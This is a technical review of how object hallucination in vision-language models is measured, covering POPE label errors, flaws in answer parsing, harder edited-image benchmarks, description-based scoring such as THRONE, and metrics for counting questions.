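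Neuhaus and Hein fixed the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and named the corrected benchmark RePOPE. They then ranked 17 models again. The F1 scores below are averages over the three settings, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Yes-rate on POPE | F1 on POPE | F1 on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) |
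| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7 (4th) | 91.1 (12th) |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 58.3% | 88.8 (11th) | 88.2 (17th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4 (14th) | 92.9 (4th) |

F1 rises for 16 of the 17 models, partly because the ambiguous questions have been removed. The exception is InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, which answers yes most often. Models that answer yes readily fall in the ranking, while those that answer yes less readily rise. POPE's wrong labels, like its balanced sampling and its use of F1, therefore favour models that answer yes readily.

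Some of the change in ranking arises because only 43% of the remaining questions have yes as the answer, so false yeses lower F1 more. Giving yes and no questions equal weight yields an F1 of 93.0 for InternVL2.5-26B and 94.7 for the 78B model. This narrows the gap, but the 78B model is still ahead, as in the new ranking.

Wrong labels also limit POPE scores. In the adversarial setting, an observer who agreed with Neuhaus and Hein about every clear case would have an F1 of about 86 if they answered no to all the ambiguous questions, or 91 if they answered yes. The best of the 17 models scores 88.3. In the random setting, the observer's range is 87 to 94.3, and three models score slightly above it, perhaps because they learned COCO's labelling mistakes in training. Small differences between the top POPE scores are therefore close to meaningless.

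Wrong "no" labels have the opposite effect, because they make correct yeses count as hallucinations. They are rare overall but concentrated among the answers scored as false yeses. *DASH* checked 137 POPE answers that counted as false yeses for PaliGemma and found that the object was present in 25.5% of them, while another 22.6% were ambiguous. For this model the two kinds of label error largely cancel out, since RePOPE raises its average number of false yeses per setting only from 46 to 53.

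### One set of answers, two scores

The third problem arises after the model has answered. Some evaluation programs compare the scores the model assigns to two entries in its vocabulary, "yes" and "no", and take the higher-scoring one as the answer instead of using the text the model generated.

Jayakumar and Thilak found that answer parsing can fail because it checks the wrong vocabulary entries. LLaVA-1.5-7B's vocabulary has four entries each for "yes" and "no", with and without a capital letter and with and without a leading space. On all 9,000 POPE questions, the model produced the version with a capital and a leading space. A program that compares the lower-case entries without a space is therefore choosing between two entries that the model never produced.

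The faulty comparison records every yes from the model as a yes, but it can also record a no as a yes. In the adversarial setting, it did this to 924 of the model's 1,644 noes, of which 660 had been correct and 264 had been misses.

| Adversarial setting | Faulty reading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-rate | 76.0% | 45.2% |
| Precision | 63.1% | 86.6% |
| Recall | 95.9% | 78.3% |
| F1 | 76.1% | 82.2% |

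The faulty parsing also lowered F1 by 5.4 points in the popular setting and 3.2 in the random one. It makes a slightly cautious model appear to answer yes to almost every question.

Whether this has distorted published results is unknown. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that each report a method for reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The papers' adversarial F1 scores for the unmodified model range from 73.5 to 82.1. Five of the six report improvements smaller than the 6.1 points that answer parsing alone can produce. None of the papers states its parsing method, and differences in prompts or numerical precision could also explain the spread. A comparison within one paper is still informative if both scores come from the same procedure, but comparing a new method with a baseline copied from another paper is risky.

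Reading Qwen2-VL-7B's answers with LLaVA-1.5's two vocabulary entries gives an F1 of about 66.7, the score for answering yes to everything. Using a list of all eight entries gives zero. The correct F1 is between 84.6 and 86.7. Searching the generated text for "yes" or "no" worked for four of the five models but gave InstructBLIP an F1 of 66.7 in every setting, because the searched text didn't begin with the answer. The yes-rate can't be used to detect this error, since it is 100% whether the model always says yes or the program reads every answer as yes. For this reason, the constant answers that Huang and colleagues recorded for Qwen2.5-VL-72B might be worth rechecking, though nothing in their paper suggests a reading error.

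Sometimes a model doesn't answer yes or no. In *DASH*, GPT-4o-mini gave a valid reply for only 77.5% of the POPE images. Leaving out the rest could raise or lower the score, depending on which questions the model failed to answer.

Answer parsing is the easiest of the three problems to fix. Looking up the right entries in each model's vocabulary gave F1 scores between 80 and 92 for all five models in the audit. A paper needs only to state its parsing method and publish the raw answers so that others can rescore them.

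### Are the questions simply too easy?

All of these faults can be repaired within the yes/no format. POPE's defenders can therefore reasonably argue that the format is sound and that the problem is POPE's easy questions and badly labelled pictures. Neuhaus and Hein take roughly this view. They point out that many models still get more than 90% of both kinds of question right after relabelling, and they recommend adding a test with harder absent objects.

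*BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) makes the questions harder by changing the pictures. Its 1,727 edited images are copies of POPE's 500 images, each with one kind of object erased. An image-editing model filled in the background, and people removed leftover shadows and fragments, since a stray tail would reveal that a cat had been there. The benchmark has 26,118 image-question pairs.

For an erased object, the correct answer changes from yes to no. Moon and colleagues sort the results into three groups whose shares add up to 100%:

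- **True understanding:** both answers are right.
- **Ignorance:** both are wrong, so the model denies the object when it is there and reports it when it is gone.
- **Stubbornness:** the model gives the same answer both times.

They also measure how often an edit changes the model's answer about some other object, which they call indecision.

Unlike POPE, BEAF can expose correct answers that were guesses. If a model says there is an apple in a kitchen and repeats it after the apple has been removed, its first answer was probably a guess from the scene, which POPE would have counted as correct. In tests by Chan and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 83.7% of the BEAF questions and 78.6% of the pairs correctly. The pair score is probably not the same as true understanding. The correct answer is yes for only 34% of the questions in their version, so many pairs must concern objects that the edit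 left alone.

Pham and Schott's benchmark, H-POPE, uses ordinary COCO photographs, as POPE does, but follows questions about whether an object is present with questions about its colour, material or shape. The hardest version takes the attribute from something else in the picture, for instance by asking whether a road sign is green when the tree beside it is. With randomly chosen wrong answers, InstructBLIP got 86% of the presence questions and 72% of the attribute questions right. In the hardest version, it got 74% and 64%.

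However, more detailed questions need more precise labels. In one of Pham and Schott's examples, the answer key describes a fence as both iron and metal. The model said it was metal but not iron and lost a point for the second answer, although a photograph may not show which metal a fence is made of. Labels like this may explain some of the gap between objects and attributes.

DASH takes the search for difficult pictures furthest. It uses an image generator to produce pictures in which a model reports an object that a separate object detector doesn't find, then searches a collection of billions of images for similar real photographs. This reveals errors that few people would think to test for. PaliGemma reported a leopard in pictures of beads, and LLaVA-NeXT reported a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs. The resulting benchmark, DASH-B, uses 1,341 images that misled both Qwen2-VL and Llama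 3.2-VL. The table shows how often other models correctly said no.

| Model | Absent objects rejected, POPE | Absent objects rejected, DASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 97.3% | 40.9% |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9% | 44.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.7% (valid replies only) | 76.7% |

The researchers chose these images for being misleading, but the rates show that a model can reject 97% of POPE's absent objects and still invent objects.

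### Missing parts and the models of 2026

The best evidence for the defenders comes from a test of recent models, *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It has 452 pairs of images, each consisting of a photograph of an everyday object and an edited copy that lacks one part the object can't work without, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. Models must say whether the part is clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible, which is nearly a yes/no question. Either of the first two answers is wrong for an edited image.

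In October 2026 the researchers tested nine models released that year. Balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on original and edited images, ranged from 67.9% for MiMo v2.6 Pro to 83.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Three human annotators reached 98.8%. The models scored 94% to 100% on the original images but only 40% to 70% on the edited ones. All nine missed the same 73 removals.

The comparison slightly favors people. The annotators' own answers decided which images needed re-editing, and they rated the edited pictures as showing more signs of tampering than the originals, which may have helped them. But these advantages would have to be large to explain the 15-point gap between people and the best model.

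MissingBench-Verified also shows why F1 is a poor main metric. GPT-6.1 Sol reported the missing part as visible in 53% of the edited images, yet its results would still give an F1 of 79 if scored as a POPE-style test.

Answering habits still affect the score, too. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B detected 29% of the removals with the standard prompt. When told to act as a careful visual inspector and work step by step, it detected 46%, but its false alarms on the originals rose from about 3% to 7.5%. The new prompt made the model more likely to say that something was missing, and also somewhat better at distinguishing the edited images from the originals.

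Luo and colleagues then replaced the closed question with an open one, asking five of the models to list every part they could see. The removed part was missing from the list for 51% to 80% of the edited images. Models also leave out parts that are present, and correcting for this gave detection rates of 40% to 67%. The five models ranked in the same order as on the closed question, and no model's detection rate differed by more than 8 points between the two. At least for named parts of a single object, a well-made closed question and an open one give similar results.

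### What a better yes/no question still can't record

The defenders are therefore right that closed questions can be hard enough to separate the models of 2026. Careful pairing can also remove most of the reward for saying yes. The remaining limits are that each question must name one thing in advance and gets only a one-word answer.

A yes doesn't show what the model saw. If a plate holds both parsley and a small piece of broccoli, a model that misses the broccoli and mistakes the parsley for broccoli will still be correct when it says yes to broccoli. The question also covers only what the tester thought to ask about, as in the cartoon frog example.

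Presence questions are most seriously limited when a picture contains several objects of the same kind. BEAF has to erase every object of a class from the picture. If the editors removed only one apple of three, the correct answer to "Is there an apple?" would still be yes, and a model that missed the change would not lose any points. MissingBench-Verified avoids this problem for bicycles by asking about the front wheel, because the two wheels have different names. Six identical chairs have no separate names, so if a model counts seven, no presence question can single out the invented one.

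| Defect | Direction of error | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of saying yes | Raises recall and usually F1, lowers precision | Publish the yes-rate; use pairs with opposite answers and require both to be right |
| Habit of saying no | Lowers recall and usually F1, raises precision | The same |
| Wrong "yes" labels | Count invented objects as hits and correct noes as misses; favour models that say yes readily | Corrected labels, as in RePOPE |
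| Wrong "no" labels | Count real objects as hallucinations | Corrected labels, with a human check of each model's false yeses |
| Faulty reading of answers | Lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 by 3 to 6 points; can give other models 0 or 66.7 | Use each model's own vocabulary, state the method and publish the raw answers |
| Absent objects that are easy to reject | Raises precision and F1 | Edited or misleading images, as in BEAF, DASH-B and MissingBench-Verified |
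| Several objects of one kind | Extra or overlooked ones cost nothing | None within "Is there a…?" |

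## Why do models describe objects that they deny when asked directly?

*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LLaVA-1.5. The model described a living room with a dining table and a potted plant on the floor, but neither was there. When the researchers asked "Is there a dining table in the image?" and then asked about the plant, the model answered no both times.

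A presence question names the object, so the model only has to check whether it is in the picture. In a free-form description, the model has to choose what to mention, and its own earlier words influence that choice. After "The living room features a sofa, a television and a", "dining table" is a likely continuation based on the text alone.

Longer descriptions are riskier for two reasons. The first is arithmetic. If each object in a description has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being invented, independently of the others, the chance of at least one invention among $k$ objects is

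$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the chance of at least one error is about 10% for two objects and 40% for ten. Second, $\varepsilon$ may rise as the text gets longer, because the model's own words make up a growing share of its input.

### Does the model's own text mislead it?

In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) examined 16,000 InstructBLIP descriptions in which people had marked the errors, and found that errors were more common towards the end. They suggest that early mistakes lead to later ones, and that models follow templates from their training. For example, LLaVA-1.5 tends to begin a second paragraph with "In addition to", and then has to add something. But descriptions may also start with the large, obvious objects and leave the difficult ones until last, which would produce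 the same pattern.

They also fed one of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions back to it without the picture and compared the probabilities of each next token with those it gave when it had the picture. Many hardly changed. This is only suggestive, since the test used a single image and many words in a sentence don't depend on the picture.

*Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) provides cleaner evidence with a benchmark called ROPE. The researchers drew red boxes around five objects in a picture and asked the model to name each one from a list of 50 classes. In one version, the first four objects belonged to the same class and the fifth to a different one. When the researchers filled in the first four answers correctly, LLaVA's accuracy on the fifth fell to almost zero, and nearly all its errors repeated the earlier class. Accuracy was 23% when they asked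 about the fifth object alone and 19% when they put it first of the five. The preceding text, though true, was enough to stop the model from identifying objects it could otherwise recognize.

Most models also did worse when they had to name five objects at once. These are the results for mixed objects in images from outside the original training sets:

| Model | One object at a time | Five at once |
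|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 42.7% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 51.7% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4V | 47.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 63.5% | 63.3% |

GPT-4o, the best model in the test, lost almost no accuracy. An object's position in the list also had little effect overall, which counts against the idea that errors simply build up as the text goes on. The errors in ROPE are wrong names for objects that are in the image, so it tests how earlier text influences a model but doesn't measure how often a model invents objects in ordinary prose.

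### How THRONE scores a description

To measure that, Kaul and colleagues built THRONE, the main benchmark in their paper. They gave eleven models the same neutral request, "Describe this image in detail.", for 5,000 COCO images. They then gave each description, without the image, to three small language models, versions of FLAN-T5 with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. For each of COCO's 80 object classes, they asked these judge models whether the object is in the image, whether the text implies that it is, and whether the text explicitly mentions it.

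That gives nine answers per class. An object counts as described if all nine are yes and as not described if all nine are no. THRONE leaves out every case where the answers are mixed.

A language model can handle sentences that CHAIR's word matching gets wrong. One description of a fruit shop called the display an inviting sight for shoppers. CHAIR counted "shoppers" as a person, although the sentence doesn't claim any shoppers are in the picture. CHAIR also counts the "seat" in "toilet seat" as a chair.

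Kaul and colleagues calculate precision and recall for each class, average them over the classes, and combine them in the precision-weighted F0.5:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{0.25 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

MiniGPT-4's descriptions are more precise than complete, and it scores 75.5 on this measure and 69.7 on F1. The table lists eight of the eleven models.

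| Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Median length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Mistral | 84.4 | 64.2 | 77.5 | 524 |
| LLaVA-1.3 | 79.9 | 65.3 | 76.5 | 532 |
| InstructBLIP | 77.2 | 71.9 | 76.1 | 525 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 79.9 | 61.8 | 75.5 | 473 |
| LRV-Instruction-v2 | 78.4 | 58.8 | 73.5 | 103 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 66.8 | 509 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 66.3 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 555 |
| Otter-Image | 25.2 | 16.9 | 22.9 | 257 |

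Kaul and colleagues conclude that the best models invent about 20% of the objects they name. The table implies 16% for LLaVA-Mistral, but a supplementary table gives that model a precision of 78.0, which would mean 22%. In a hand check of 90 descriptions, 69 of the 71 false objects were plain inventions, and only two were plausible confusions, such as mistaking a squash racket for a tennis racket.

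Requiring a unanimous vote lowers these figures. Split votes account for 2.9% of MiniGPT-4's 400,000 labels, or 11,600 labels, which is roughly the number of objects unanimously judged to be mentioned in its descriptions. With a simple majority instead, MiniGPT-4's share of invented objects rises from 20% to 27%, and LLaVA-Mistral's from 16% to 22%. The ranking of the models stays nearly the same.

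### Does a good POPE score predict a good description?

Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between POPE and THRONE was 0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.4 with POPE-C, the version that asks about every class. The paper's abstract describes the two kinds of hallucination as often anti-correlated, but a correlation of 0.2 doesn't support that.

Eleven models are too few to establish much either way. The 95% confidence interval around 0.2 runs from about −0.5 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be moderately negative or fairly strongly positive. The models also aren't independent, since six of them are older and newer versions of the same three models. In each pair the newer version generally did better on POPE and worse on THRONE, but in two of the pairs the THRONE difference was less than one point.

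Response bias probably explains part of the mismatch. LLaVA-1.3's precision and recall on POPE imply that it answered yes to about 85% of the questions. This bias greatly lowers its POPE score but has no direct equivalent when the model describes an image.

Changing one model is more informative than ranking eleven. Kaul and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 the same object-listing training as LLaVA-1.3. The share of invented objects in its descriptions fell from 30% to 14%, while its F1 on POPE rose only from 86.1 to 86.7. That looks as if POPE had missed the improvement. But the published precision and recall imply that the false-yes rate also halved, from 20% to 9.5%, and F1 hardly moved because recall fell at the same time. **In this case the yes/no questions did detect the change, and the headline score hid it.**

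### How often does a model deny its own description?

To test this, Sun and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B write 500 descriptions, used a language model to extract the objects, and asked LLaVA about each one, allowing only yes or no as an answer. LLaVA answered no about 10% of the time. The researchers also combined the results of three object detectors into a single probability, which mostly agreed with the no answers. They note that LLaVA-1.5 was trained on questions with a fixed answer format, which may have made it unusually good at answering them.

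Han and colleagues checked such answers by hand. When LLaVA-1.5 was asked about objects from its own descriptions, 94% of its "no" answers and 97% of its "yes" answers were correct. These percentages are rough because the check covered 100 questions per model, split among objects, attributes and relations.

Combining the two studies gives an estimate of how many invented objects LLaVA-1.5 would deny if asked directly. Of every 100 objects it names, it answers "no" to about 10 when asked whether they are present, and 9.4 of those are absent from the image. Of the 90 it confirms, 2.7 are also absent. So about 12 of the 100 objects are invented, and the model would deny nearly four-fifths of them.

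Han and colleagues used these denials as a training signal, without human labels. The model writes three descriptions of an image, then answers a yes/no question about whether each object it mentioned is present. A description with fewer "no" answers counts as better than one with more, and training makes the model more likely to write the better one. They measured the results on the AMBER benchmark, where the hallucination rate is the share of descriptions with at least one invented object and coverage is the share of real objects mentioned.

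| Model | Hallucination rate, before and after | Coverage, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4%, then 10.3% | 51.4%, then 50.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 49.5%, then 32.4% | 63.1%, then 59.7% |

After training, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned almost as many real objects as before, so it didn't improve by describing less of the picture. This is good evidence that the model already had information about the picture that it wasn't using when it wrote descriptions. The training also raised the share of absent objects it correctly rejected in yes/no questions from 71.5% to 91.7%, though its accuracy on questions about relations between objects fell from 73.9% to 64.5%. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucination rate fell only from 26.6% to 25.2%. Its descriptions and answers may have contradicted each other less often, leaving it less to learn from.

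*Beyond Saying Less* (2026) works in the opposite direction by giving the model its own earlier description, along with the image, before a direct question. The prompt for that description includes an instruction to stick to visible content. This is a sensible precaution, since an invented plant in the description could encourage the model to answer yes when asked about a plant.

When a model's description contradicts its yes/no answer, the contradiction doesn't show which one is wrong. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a picture of a person holding a spoon. The model said there was no spoon, although the parts of the network that locate objects were focused on it. In another picture, the model took features of a toilet as evidence of a sink and said a sink was there.

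### Why did POPE's own check find no conflict?

Li and colleagues had anticipated the problem and compared two models' POPE answers with their captions.

| | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that got a no | 1,303 | 1,445 |
| Of these, mentioned in a caption | 0 | 5 |
| Objects mentioned in a caption | 664 | 1,034 |
| Of these, confirmed with a yes | 664 | 961 |

The upper half of the table is less impressive than it looks because there was little chance of overlap. Most of the objects that got a no were absent, and a caption names only a few objects. The lower half is closer to what Sun and colleagues measured. For MiniGPT-4, 73 of the 1,034 objects, or 7%, didn't get a yes, close to LLaVA-1.5's 10%. But the upper half shows only five contradictions, and Li and colleagues don't explain the other 68 objects. MiniGPT-4 may have given replies with neither a yes nor a no, or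 the two counts may cover different questions.

InstructBLIP's perfect record is probably due to its eight-word captions, which have room for only one or two prominent objects. Those are the objects a model is least likely to get wrong in either format.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide a test of this explanation in *Measuring the Measurers*. They gave the same models two requests with the same meaning, "Describe the image." and "Provide a description of the image.", and some models gave answers of very different lengths. The percentages are the shares of mentioned objects that the models invented, measured on AMBER.

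| Model | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 81 words, 8.5% | 11 words, 3.1% |
| InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL | 105 words, 15.1% | 10 words, 3.7% |
| InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B | 56 words, 10.9% | 23 words, 4.4% |
| Otter | 47 words, 10.2% | 63 words, 12.8% |

In all four cases, the longer text had a higher share of hallucinated objects. This is a rate per object, so the increase isn't just due to the longer text mentioning more objects. But length is a poor predictor of hallucination across different models. In the THRONE results, LRV-Instruction-v2 hallucinates about as much in 103 characters as MiniGPT-4 does in 473.

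InstructBLIP also wrote long descriptions for THRONE, with a median of 525 characters, and 23% of the objects in them were invented. The rate was about 2.5% in the captions that Li and colleagues collected. So length probably explains most of the conflict between POPE's check and the later studies. The decisive test would be to ask InstructBLIP about the objects in its long descriptions, but none of these papers does this.

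A model can confirm every object it described and still be wrong about some of them. If 2.5% of the 664 objects InstructBLIP described were invented, it said yes to about 17 objects that weren't there.

### What open scoring costs

Kaul and colleagues had a person check 165 descriptions and estimated that about 96% of THRONE's judgements are correct, compared with 91% for CHAIR. Many of THRONE's remaining errors come from COCO's definitions. COCO counts a computer monitor as a TV, but a language model given a description of a monitor will answer that there is no TV. An error rate of 4% is tolerable when a model invents 20% of the objects it describes, but it makes gaps of one or two points between models hard to interpret.

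The list of classes also affects the score. When Kaul and colleagues switched from COCO to Objects365, which has a much longer list, the best model's precision fell from 84.4% to 57.8%. Models ranked similarly on both datasets, with a correlation of 0.9 once one outlier was excluded. For LLaVA-1.5, the published share of invented objects is 8% on AMBER, 25% on a COCO-based test called Object HalBench, and 30% on THRONE. Open scores are therefore useful for comparing models on one benchmark, but a model's hallucination rate means little without the name of the test.

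Recent papers avoid fixed lists by using a large vision-language model as the judge. *SAVAA* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to pick out every false word in a response, including wrong numbers. *SAGE* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro to rate accuracy and detail separately, so that a model can't score well by saying very little. But such a judge can be prone to the same errors as the model it is judging.

*Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) introduces *PROVE*, a benchmark built from human-written image descriptions that average 136 words. *PROVE* turns each description into a list of facts about objects, attributes and relations. A language model uses these facts to write open questions, along with small programs that check the answers against them. The benchmark has 10,600 questions. It scores each response on helpfulness, the share of the correct answer's facts that the response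 includes, and truthfulness, the share of the response's own facts that the description or the image supports.

Prabhu and colleagues report a trade-off between helpfulness and truthfulness, but their scores give it little support. GPT-4o, the most helpful of the twelve models, scored 57.9 for helpfulness and 85.7 for truthfulness, while LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 50.5 and 87.3. Across all twelve models, however, the correlation was 0.1, and a real trade-off would make it clearly negative. The truthfulness scores also span only five points, on a measure that overstates truthfulness by 11% on average and has a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings. Yan and colleagues provide better evidence that models make more errors when they say more, because they compare each model with itself on two requests. The retraining of LLaVA-1.5 shows that the trade-off isn't fixed.

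### Which kind of test is more trustworthy?

Yan and colleagues also compared the benchmarks, using 20 versions of nine open models. They ran each benchmark twice with different random seeds, then again with reworded questions, and compared a sample of the results with human judgements. All figures are correlations, where 1 is perfect.

| Benchmark | Format | Repeated | Reworded | Human judgement |
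|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, questions | Yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, descriptions | Description | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Description | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal | Open questions | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Open questions | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HQH | Open questions | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Closed tests match human judgement better because a yes or a no leaves little to misread. But their results can change a lot when the question is reworded, which contradicts the stability that Li and colleagues claimed for POPE. Rewording lowered Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy from 79.1% to 50.0% and its yes-rate from 32.5% to 2.1%.

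The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the yes/no questions were reworded by negating them, which flipped the correct answer, while the open requests were reworded only with synonyms. Some of the drop may come from trouble with negation. A model with a strong bias toward one answer would also fail this test by design, and several of the models had such a bias.

HQH, Yan and colleagues' own benchmark, does well on all three measures. Its questions are open but specific, for instance about colour or number, and GPT-4o compares each answer with a reference. The scoring also counts false claims that a model adds after its main answer, which yes/no scoring misses. GLM-4V-9B got the main answer wrong in 32% of cases, but 42% of its responses contained at least one error. These additions depend largely on the answer format. When the researchers gave MiniGPT-v2 the marker used for short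 answers in its training, its extra false claims fell from 0.68 per response to 0.04, while errors in the main answer fell only from 67.5% to 62.2%.

### Is the gap still there in 2026?

Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2023 and 2025. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (August 2026) tests 29 models on objects spread over several pictures. Their average accuracy is 36.1%, and the best two, both from 2025, are Gemini 2.5 Pro with 64.4% and GPT-5 with 63.1%. The overall scores don't separate descriptions from direct questions.

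The closest comparison for 2026 models is the parts-listing test by Luo and colleagues, which gave results similar to those of their closed question. That result and GPT-4o's on ROPE both suggest that the gap is small. But a request to list every part of a bicycle leaves a model little choice about what to mention, and the gap may be different for the longer, looser descriptions that people ask for. Researchers could test this with little effort by having a current model describe a few hundred photographs, asking it about every object it named, and having people check both sets of answers.

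## What does "how many?" show that "is there?" cannot?

A presence question such as "Is there a dog in the image?" tests only whether there is at least one dog, so it detects only whether a model reports an absent object or denies a present one. A model can correctly answer yes and still give any wrong count above zero.

Take five photographs with 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 dogs, and two models that answer "How many dogs are there?" like this:

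| True number | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

If each model says yes whenever its own count would be above zero, both get all five presence questions right. Both also give the exact number for two of the five photographs, or 40%. Their mean absolute errors are far apart:

$$\text{MAE}_A = \frac{0+0+1+1+2}{5} = 0.8 \qquad \text{MAE}_B = \frac{0+0+6+4+8}{5} = 3.6$$

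Model B reports six dogs that don't exist in the third photograph and overlooks eight of the nine in the last.

### Scoring a count

Exact accuracy is the obvious score for a counting question, but it treats an answer of 3 and an answer of 10 as equally bad when there are four dogs. Researchers had noticed this well before vision-language models. Chattopadhyay, Vedantam and colleagues (2016), in *Counting Everyday Objects in Everyday Scenes*, scored dedicated counting systems by root mean squared error, which squares each error before averaging and so gives large errors extra weight:

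$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_j - y_j)^2}$$

They also used a relative version that divides each squared error by $y_j + 1$. Their reason was that a mistake of one matters more when there are two objects than when there are 25. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, add off-by-one accuracy, the share of answers within one of the true number. On the five photographs, the scores are:

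| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Off-by-one accuracy | 80% | 40% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Root mean squared error | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Relative version | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Average error with its sign | −0.8 | −1.2 |

The last row is misleading because the six dogs model B invented cancel half of the twelve it missed, making it look almost as good as model A. Measuring invented objects requires adding up the overcounts and undercounts separately.

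Real results also show that a model can count exactly more often and still have a larger average error. Che and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on generated pictures with one to ten objects. It counted exactly in 54% of the photorealistic pictures and 33% of the pictures of coloured polygons, yet its mean absolute error was 3.6 on the photorealistic pictures and 1.7 on the polygons. Since correct answers add nothing to the error, its wrong answers on the photorealistic pictures must have been off by almost eight on average, probably because some were far too large. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Asking the model to list a point for each object raised its exact accuracy from 25% to 41%, but also raised its mean absolute error from 3.8 to 7.2.

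Accuracy and root mean squared error both need a baseline that ignores the picture, because most everyday counts are small. In the older benchmark *TallyQA* (2018), always answering "one" is right for 53.5% of the simple questions and 43.9% of the complex ones, which add conditions such as what the objects are doing. Always answering "two" is right for only 24.5% of the simple questions, but its root mean squared error is lower than for "one" (1.56 against 1.78). *Interpretable Counting for Visual Question Answering* (2017) also found that the two measures are not redundant, since one of its models clearly lagged in accuracy but had a competitive root mean squared error.

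Relative error especially favors small guesses. In tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues on COCO objects that are present, always answering "one" had a relative error of 0.80, while the best system they trained had 0.81. The trained systems did better on ordinary root mean squared error, where the best had 1.96 and always answering "one" had 2.39.

### The study that introduced number hallucination

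Zhang, Zhang and Wan (2024) argue in *Quantity Matters* for using counting questions to study hallucination in vision-language models. They define number hallucination as stating the wrong number of some kind of object in an image. Whether this should be called "hallucination" is disputed, as a later section discusses. They ask models "How many … are there in this picture?" and instruct them to answer with a single number.

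They object to yes/no questions for three reasons. People are more likely to ask for a number than to propose one and ask whether it is right. Models tend to say yes. Yes/no answers also can't show how bad an error is. Counting four cats as three may be tolerable, but counting them as ten is not.

The questions come from the COCO 2014 validation set, where the number of labelled boxes of a class gives the true count. Zhang and colleagues left out any class that COCO's workers had marked as a crowd in that image. The correct answer to about 68% of the remaining questions was "one", so a model could have done well by answering "one" every time. To prevent this, they randomly selected only about 50 questions for each combination of object and number, such as exactly three dogs. This left 20,200 questions. Because there are 80 classes, any given number up to nine is the correct answer to at most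 about 4,000 questions, or a fifth of the total.

Pictures with ten or more objects remained rare even so, and the researchers merged them into one category. That gives ten possible answers, one to nine and "ten or more", and they treated counting as sorting pictures into these ten categories. Treating an answer of "$c$" like a yes gives a precision, a recall and an F1 for each number $c$, as for presence questions, and macro-F1 is the plain average:

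$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{c} F_1(c)$$

Rare numbers therefore count as much as common ones. A second score, weighted F1, weights each number by how many questions have it as the answer. It is steadier, but it gives a higher score than the first to a model that does well only on small counts. Both scores are percentages here.

| Answers from | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 | Mean absolute error |
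|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess from 1 to 10 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 3.56 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.6 | 28.8 | 1.84 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 19.6 | 29.9 | 1.80 |
| InstructBLIP | 20.1 | 30.0 | 2.35 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.3 | 29.3 | 2.06 |
| GPT-4V, 100 questions only | 27.6 | 44.7 | 1.17 |

InstructBLIP has the highest macro-F1 of the four open models but also the largest error, much like model B in the example. Its counts are right about as often as the other models' counts, but its mistakes are bigger.

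The larger LLaVA is barely better than the smaller one. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that scaling up may not be an effective fix. The evidence is thin, because the two versions use the same vision encoder and differ in the size of the language model. If the problem is how the encoder represents crowded scenes, this comparison would not reveal it.

GPT-4V did clearly better than the open models, but the researchers could afford to test it on only 100 questions. That is about ten questions for each of the ten number categories, so its macro-F1 in particular could easily have been several points higher or lower. It also made at least one large error, reporting four cars in a picture of two.

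### How bad is an error of two?

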